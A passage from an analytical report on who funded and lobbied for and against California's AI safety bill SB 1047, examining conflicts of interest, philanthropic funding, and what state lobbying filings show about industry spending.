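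Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would mainly check whether a company had done what it promised, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Gorrell answered that auditors would still need the kind of test data Gray Swan's tools could produce. He also noticed that Hendrycks called himself an adviser while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

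On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on SB 1047 and said it would never design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. Developers might still have bought its tools for their own safety tests, so Gorrell was probably right that the bill would have helped companies of this kind. But Hendrycks no longer stood to gain as an owner. He had a real conflict of interest while he held the stake, and he announced the divestment only after critics had pointed out the conflict. Still, his decision is decent evidence that money was not his reason for backing the bill, since few people who hoped to get rich from a law would give up their shares before it passed.

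Ball raised another possible motive that divesting shares does not remove, since people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. But neither Ball nor Gorrell shows that Hendrycks or his colleagues wanted such jobs, and Wiener dropped the proposed regulator in August.

### Open Philanthropy in Washington

Opponents could cite a 2023 Politico investigation as evidence of a wider pattern. It found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask the source of the fellows' money. Open Philanthropy replied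 that it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

All of this happened in Washington before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it is better evidence of Open Philanthropy's methods than of what happened in Sacramento. Critics in the article also feared that strict rules would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic held back until Wiener had amended it, which is evidence against the idea that the safety movement was working for those companies.

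### How supporters describe their own coalition

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, published the supporters' version in Astral Codex Ten after the veto. He relied on anonymous sources in their camp and made no attempt at neutrality. In his telling, the bill grew out of personal contacts more than a plan. Wiener had been going to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology, and an ex-girlfriend of Alexander's had explained AI risk to Wiener in his office. A sincere local movement might reach a politician this way, though most Californians lack such access.

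Alexander jokes that the third co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, "isn't part of our conspiracy". It was a progressive group that wanted CalCompute, and somebody agreed to combine its wishes with those of the safety groups. Encode Justice had begun with teenagers and, by his account, had grown to a thousand young people worldwide. By June the list of supporters also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was willing to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Fortune (2024) adds several AI startups and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. Ball therefore exaggerated when he wrote that almost everyone outside effective altruism opposed the bill.

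These allies had different aims. Alexander concedes that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA seemed mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, and ready to support almost any bill against AI. In a later essay that Alexander quotes, Ball says that Encode Justice recruited more than 100 of the union's members and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. The actors' dislike of AI was presumably sincere, but an advocacy group brought them into a fight over a different danger, much as Y Combinator brought in founders who feared prison.

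Musk's endorsement wasn't wholly spontaneous either. Hendrycks advised Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety, and Alexander gives him much of the credit for the endorsement. But the bill would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model, so Musk was supporting a burden on his own business. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter supporting the bill. Those still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly disagreeing with their employers, so their support was probably sincere.

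Supporters think the source of the money matters. A foundation that pays for advocacy does not earn more if the bill passes, whereas an investor in AI startups may lose money. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that it was "misguided" to suspect the group, its funders or its grantees of financial motives, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. This difference in incentives is a good reason to expect a grantee's arguments to be less self-serving than a company lobbyist's, though donors can still be wrong and can want power or vindication.

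Opponents can accept all this and still say that both campaigns depended on organised money. They are right about who paid and who organised. A few donors sustained the groups at the centre of the campaign for SB 1047, and those groups hired professionals to lobby for it. A philanthropic motive makes their sincerity easier to believe, but the groups were still funded organisations rather than grassroots ones.

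### The argument continues

The dispute over hidden funders continued after the bill died. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had alleged that certain AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. OpenAI also sent subpoenas that year to Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and other critics as part of its legal fight with Musk. The subpoenas show what OpenAI suspected or wanted to know, but they do not establish who was funding Encode in 2024.

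Commercial money openly supported Wiener's 2026 run for Pelosi's seat in Congress. In October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that Public First Action had reportedly put another $3 million behind him. Anthropic had provided a substantial part of the group's funding. The new sum alone may have been more than his rival Connie Chan's campaign had raised in total. Wiener won in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

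Supporters of AI regulation can no longer say that companies fund only their opponents. However, this spending is weak evidence about SB 1047, because Anthropic came to favor the bill only late in the fight.

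## What the lobbying filings record

Meta was lobbying California officials on SB 1047 by the end of March 2024, less than eight weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. The company named the bill in its report for January to March, and paid $48,000 that quarter to a lobbying firm that also named it, according to California Target Book's *SB 976* (2024). Yet legislative staff listed no AI developer among the bill's opponents in April or June. The filings are useful for finding lobbying like this, but much worse at showing how much anyone spent on a single bill.

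### Who reported lobbying on the bill

California Target Book, a guide to the state's politics, copies the bill lists from Cal-Access filings and sorts them by bill. Its pages for five other bills show which filers also named SB 1047. At least 8 organisations did so in January–March, 13 in April–June and 19 in July–September, including those whose lobbying firms named it on their behalf. The real numbers are probably higher, because an organisation that lobbied on SB 1047 but none of the other five bills would not appear. Some filers are also missing from pages where one would expect them. California Target Book's *SB 1327* (2024) has no entry for Google, although Google paid for a campaign against that bill.

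The table covers the organisations that mattered most in the fight, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). A dash marks a missing figure, not zero spending.

| Organisation | Period of 2024 in which it or its firms named SB 1047 | Total reported, July–September | Payments to firms that named SB 1047, July–September | Other bills named, July–September | Public position |
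|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April–December | Over $918,000 | $252,429 | — | — |
| California Chamber of Commerce | July–September | — | $15,000 | 4 (its firm's list) | Opposed |
| CCIA | January–September | — | — | 24 | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | January–September | — | $45,000 | 29 | Opposed |
| Google | July–September | Over $10.7 million | — | At least 30 | Opposed |
| IBM | April–September | — | $28,000 | 3 | Opposed through the AI Alliance |
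| Meta | January–September | Nearly $366,000 | $79,250 | 29 | Opposed |
| Microsoft | April–September | — | — | 14 | Officially neutral |
| a16z, OpenAI, TechNet and Y Combinator | — | — | — | — | Opposed |
| The three co-sponsors | — | — | — | — | Supported |

The totals and Google's entry come from LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*, a reprint of CalMatters' reporting. The bill lists and the payments to firms come from California Target Book.

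By the end of June, Microsoft and IBM were also lobbying on the bill, as was Amazon through outside firms. This undercuts the opponents' claim that the industry noticed the bill late. The claim may still be true of startup founders and academics, few of whom employ lobbyists in Sacramento. A listing also doesn't show what a company asked for, so any of the four could have wanted amendments rather than the bill's defeat.

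Many of the other filers had little to do with frontier AI. California Target Book's *SB 892* (2024) includes the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Pearson, the software company Workday, and the identity verification company Socure. All five also lobbied on AB 2930, a bill about automated decision tools that would have affected far more businesses. SB 1047 may have been a minor item for them. Snap named SB 1047 in its January–March report but not in its next two.

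Almost no filers stated a position on SB 1047. California Target Book's *AB 1008* (2024) shows an exception, which is one of the clearest statements of opposition in the filings. The California Land Title Association, a title insurance group, sorted its bills under headings such as "Oppose" and "Neutral", and put SB 1047 under "Oppose" in both April–June and July–September.

Some filers also seem to reuse old lists. California Target Book's *SB 1090* (2024) shows that TechEquity Collaborative, an advocacy group, named SB 1047 in its report for January to March 2025, after the deadline for overriding the veto had passed. Its list of bills was identical to the one it had filed for July to September 2024. Ballard Partners, a firm that lobbied for Amazon, also repeated its text unchanged across its reports for the last two quarters of 2024. A listing is weaker evidence of lobbying when the filer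 has repeated a long list unchanged.

### Google's $10.7 million

Google, which opposed SB 1047, reported spending $10.7 million to influence state government from July to September 2024, the quarter of the bill's final votes and veto. CalMatters (2024) calculated that this was 41 times Google's average for the first two quarters of the year. The $10.7 million is at least ten times what Google spent fighting the bill.

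Google paid $7 million of the money to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. According to LAist, the two associations spent almost all of their budgets that quarter on advertising firms in Washington, D.C., for advertisements against the two journalism bills. The taxpayers' association did not name SB 1047 in its report. CCIA listed it among 25 bills, but the reporting connects CCIA's advertisements only to the journalism bills. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) also mentions one of those bills, AB 886, when reporting Google's total.

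Google had a financial reason to spend so much on them. State senator Steve Glazer, who wrote SB 1327, estimated that his bill would raise $500 million a year from the largest platforms. In August, Google instead agreed to pay $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms, and to fund an AI programme and continue its existing grants. Glazer called the lobbying "a reflection of the cheaper alternative".

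Subtracting the two payments leaves about $950,000. That amount covered more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying of the governor's office and several state agencies, so it is only an upper limit on Google's reportable spending on SB 1047. It was still more than three times Google's average of about $261,000 for the earlier quarters, so the company's lobbying apart from the two payments had grown too. LAist describes SB 1047 as another of Google's priorities that summer.

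Wiener told CalMatters that Google's work in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity". He thought the company had concentrated on the journalism bills in Sacramento and had fought his own bill mostly online. His account is fairly credible because it would have suited him to portray Google as a big spender against his bill.

Separately, Google gave $107,500 in political donations to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, and Newsom, who was still deciding whether to sign it, received none of the money. The donations are therefore poor evidence about the fight over the bill, though they may have bought goodwill for later fights.

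Adding Google's total to CCIA's also counts some money twice. CalMatters (2025) explains that Google must report the $7 million when it buys the association's services, and CCIA must report it again when it spends the money. The two associations together spent $9.7 million on media consultants. Adding that to Google's $10.7 million would give $20.4 million, nearly twice what Google paid out.

### What companies paid outside lobbyists

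Lobbying firms' reports tie spending to SB 1047 a little more closely, because they list bills separately for each client. In July–September, Amazon paid $252,429 to five firms that named SB 1047, a little over a quarter of its total lobbying spending for the period. None of the five worked only on that bill. Amazon also paid $90,000 over two quarters to Carter, Wetch & Associates, which named only SB 1327, so that money is easier to tie to a single bill.

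The clearest sign of lobbying for a veto comes from IBM. Its lobbying firm, Kahn, Soares & Conway, reported contacting legislators about three bills from July to September, but the governor's office only about SB 1047. IBM paid the firm $28,000 that quarter, up from $14,000 the quarter before. The increase may reflect the push for a veto, or just a busier end to the legislative session.

In other cases, the payments had little relation to the amount of work. Dropbox paid its firm $36,000 in April–June and the same amount in July–September. Thomson Reuters paid its firm $8,000 in each of the first three quarters. Public Policy Advocates added SB 1047 to its list for Meta in July–September, yet Meta paid it $31,250, down from $52,083. Clients often pay a regular retainer, and adding another bill to a lobbyist's list may cost them nothing. Dividing a fee by the number of bills therefore gives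 only a rough idea of how much effort went into each.

Fees to lobbying firms also leave out a large part of what employers spend on lobbying. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $550 million* reports payments to these firms of more than $84 million for July–September, and says the firms' reports exclude the wages and expenses of clients' own lobbyists. CalMatters (2024) found nearly $168 million in lobbying spending of all kinds that quarter. Outside firms therefore received roughly half of the reported money, and perhaps somewhat more if amounts that two organisations both reported are counted once.

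a16z's best-known hire was Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and associate of Newsom. Lovely and Hashim described a16z's lobbyist as "one of Gavin Newsom's closest advisors" in their article on the campaign, but gave neither a name nor a fee. Kinney's firm, Axiom Advisors, also worked for Meta, and named SB 1047 among its subjects in the two quarters from April to September. Meta paid it $80,000 over those six months. However, Meta had already paid Axiom $338,000 in 2023, before the bill existed, so it had not hired the firm for this fight.

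a16z's hire is more telling, because Lovely and Hashim list it among the steps the investment firm took to kill SB 1047. It suggests that a16z wanted access to the one person who could veto the bill. Knowing the fee would help to show how much a16z valued that access. It would not show whether Kinney discussed the bill with Newsom, or whether he changed the governor's mind.

### Did industry vastly outspend the supporters?

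The sums below all cover July–September 2024. They depend heavily on what one counts, and the smaller ones are not necessarily more accurate.

| What one adds up | Sum | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Google's total and the two associations' spending on media consultants | $20.4 million | Counts most of the associations' money twice |
| The totals of Google, Amazon and Meta | $12.0 million | Most of it paid for the journalism campaign |
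| The same three totals without Google's payments to the associations | $2.2 million | Covers every bill the companies lobbied on |
| Payments by Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce, IBM and Meta to firms that named SB 1047 | $167,250 | Covers other bills, and omits staff lobbyists and advertising |
| The same payments, divided evenly among the subjects each firm listed | About $34,000 | Nobody knows how the firms divided their time |

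A reasonable upper bound on what Google, Amazon and Meta together spent on reportable lobbying against SB 1047 is $2.2 million, assuming that the associations spent Google's money on the journalism campaign. The actual amount is probably far lower, since Google and Meta each named about 30 bills and Amazon may not have opposed this one. The industry's total could be higher than $2.2 million, because that figure excludes Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, a16z and the trade groups' own money. The filings show that opponents paid people to lobby on the bill but don't establish a minimum amount, so the lower bound is barely above zero.

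The supporters' spending is even less certain. The table of filers has no figures for the three co-sponsors, which had their own professional lobbyists. California Target Book's pages for other bills are more likely to miss a group that lobbied only on SB 1047 than a company that lobbied on thirty bills. The pages show that the California Labor Federation named SB 1047 and 41 other bills in July–September, but not which side it took.

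Counting a supporter's entire lobbying budget as spending on SB 1047 would be as misleading as counting Google's. The state council of the Service Employees International Union supported the bill, and LAist reports that the union has spent nearly $82 million on lobbying in California since 2005, or about $4 million a year. But the union lobbies mainly on other subjects.

Industry probably outspent the bill's supporters. Businesses and business groups made up 17 of the 19 organisations that named the bill in July–September. Not all of them opposed it, but the known opponents included several companies and associations that already had lobbyists working in Sacramento. The filings don't give a spending figure for either side, so they can't show that industry "vastly" outspent the supporters. A supporter could fairly say that the opponents had far more lobbying capacity, but the filings don't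 support the claim that they spent $10 million or more to defeat SB 1047.

### Opposition that the reports can miss

NetChoice, a technology trade group, signed the August letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. It paid its lobbying firm, Capitol Advocacy, $60,000 that quarter, but the firm's report named only two other bills, so it does not show NetChoice's opposition to SB 1047. The report may still be accurate, since NetChoice could have signed the joint letter without asking the firm to work on the bill.

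A company can also work against a bill without publicly opposing it. The Markup reported in 2025 that Google had organised opposition to a privacy bill while taking no public position on it. A legislative list of opponents would have omitted Google and included only the opponents it had helped to organise. Google's quarterly report could not by itself have shown that Google opposed the bill, even if it had named the bill.

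That episode is a reason to look closely at companies that lobbied on SB 1047 without a known position. Amazon is the most obvious candidate, since five of its lobbying firms named the bill in the quarter when Newsom vetoed it. The episode does not show that Google, which opposed the bill under its own name, secretly recruited other opponents.
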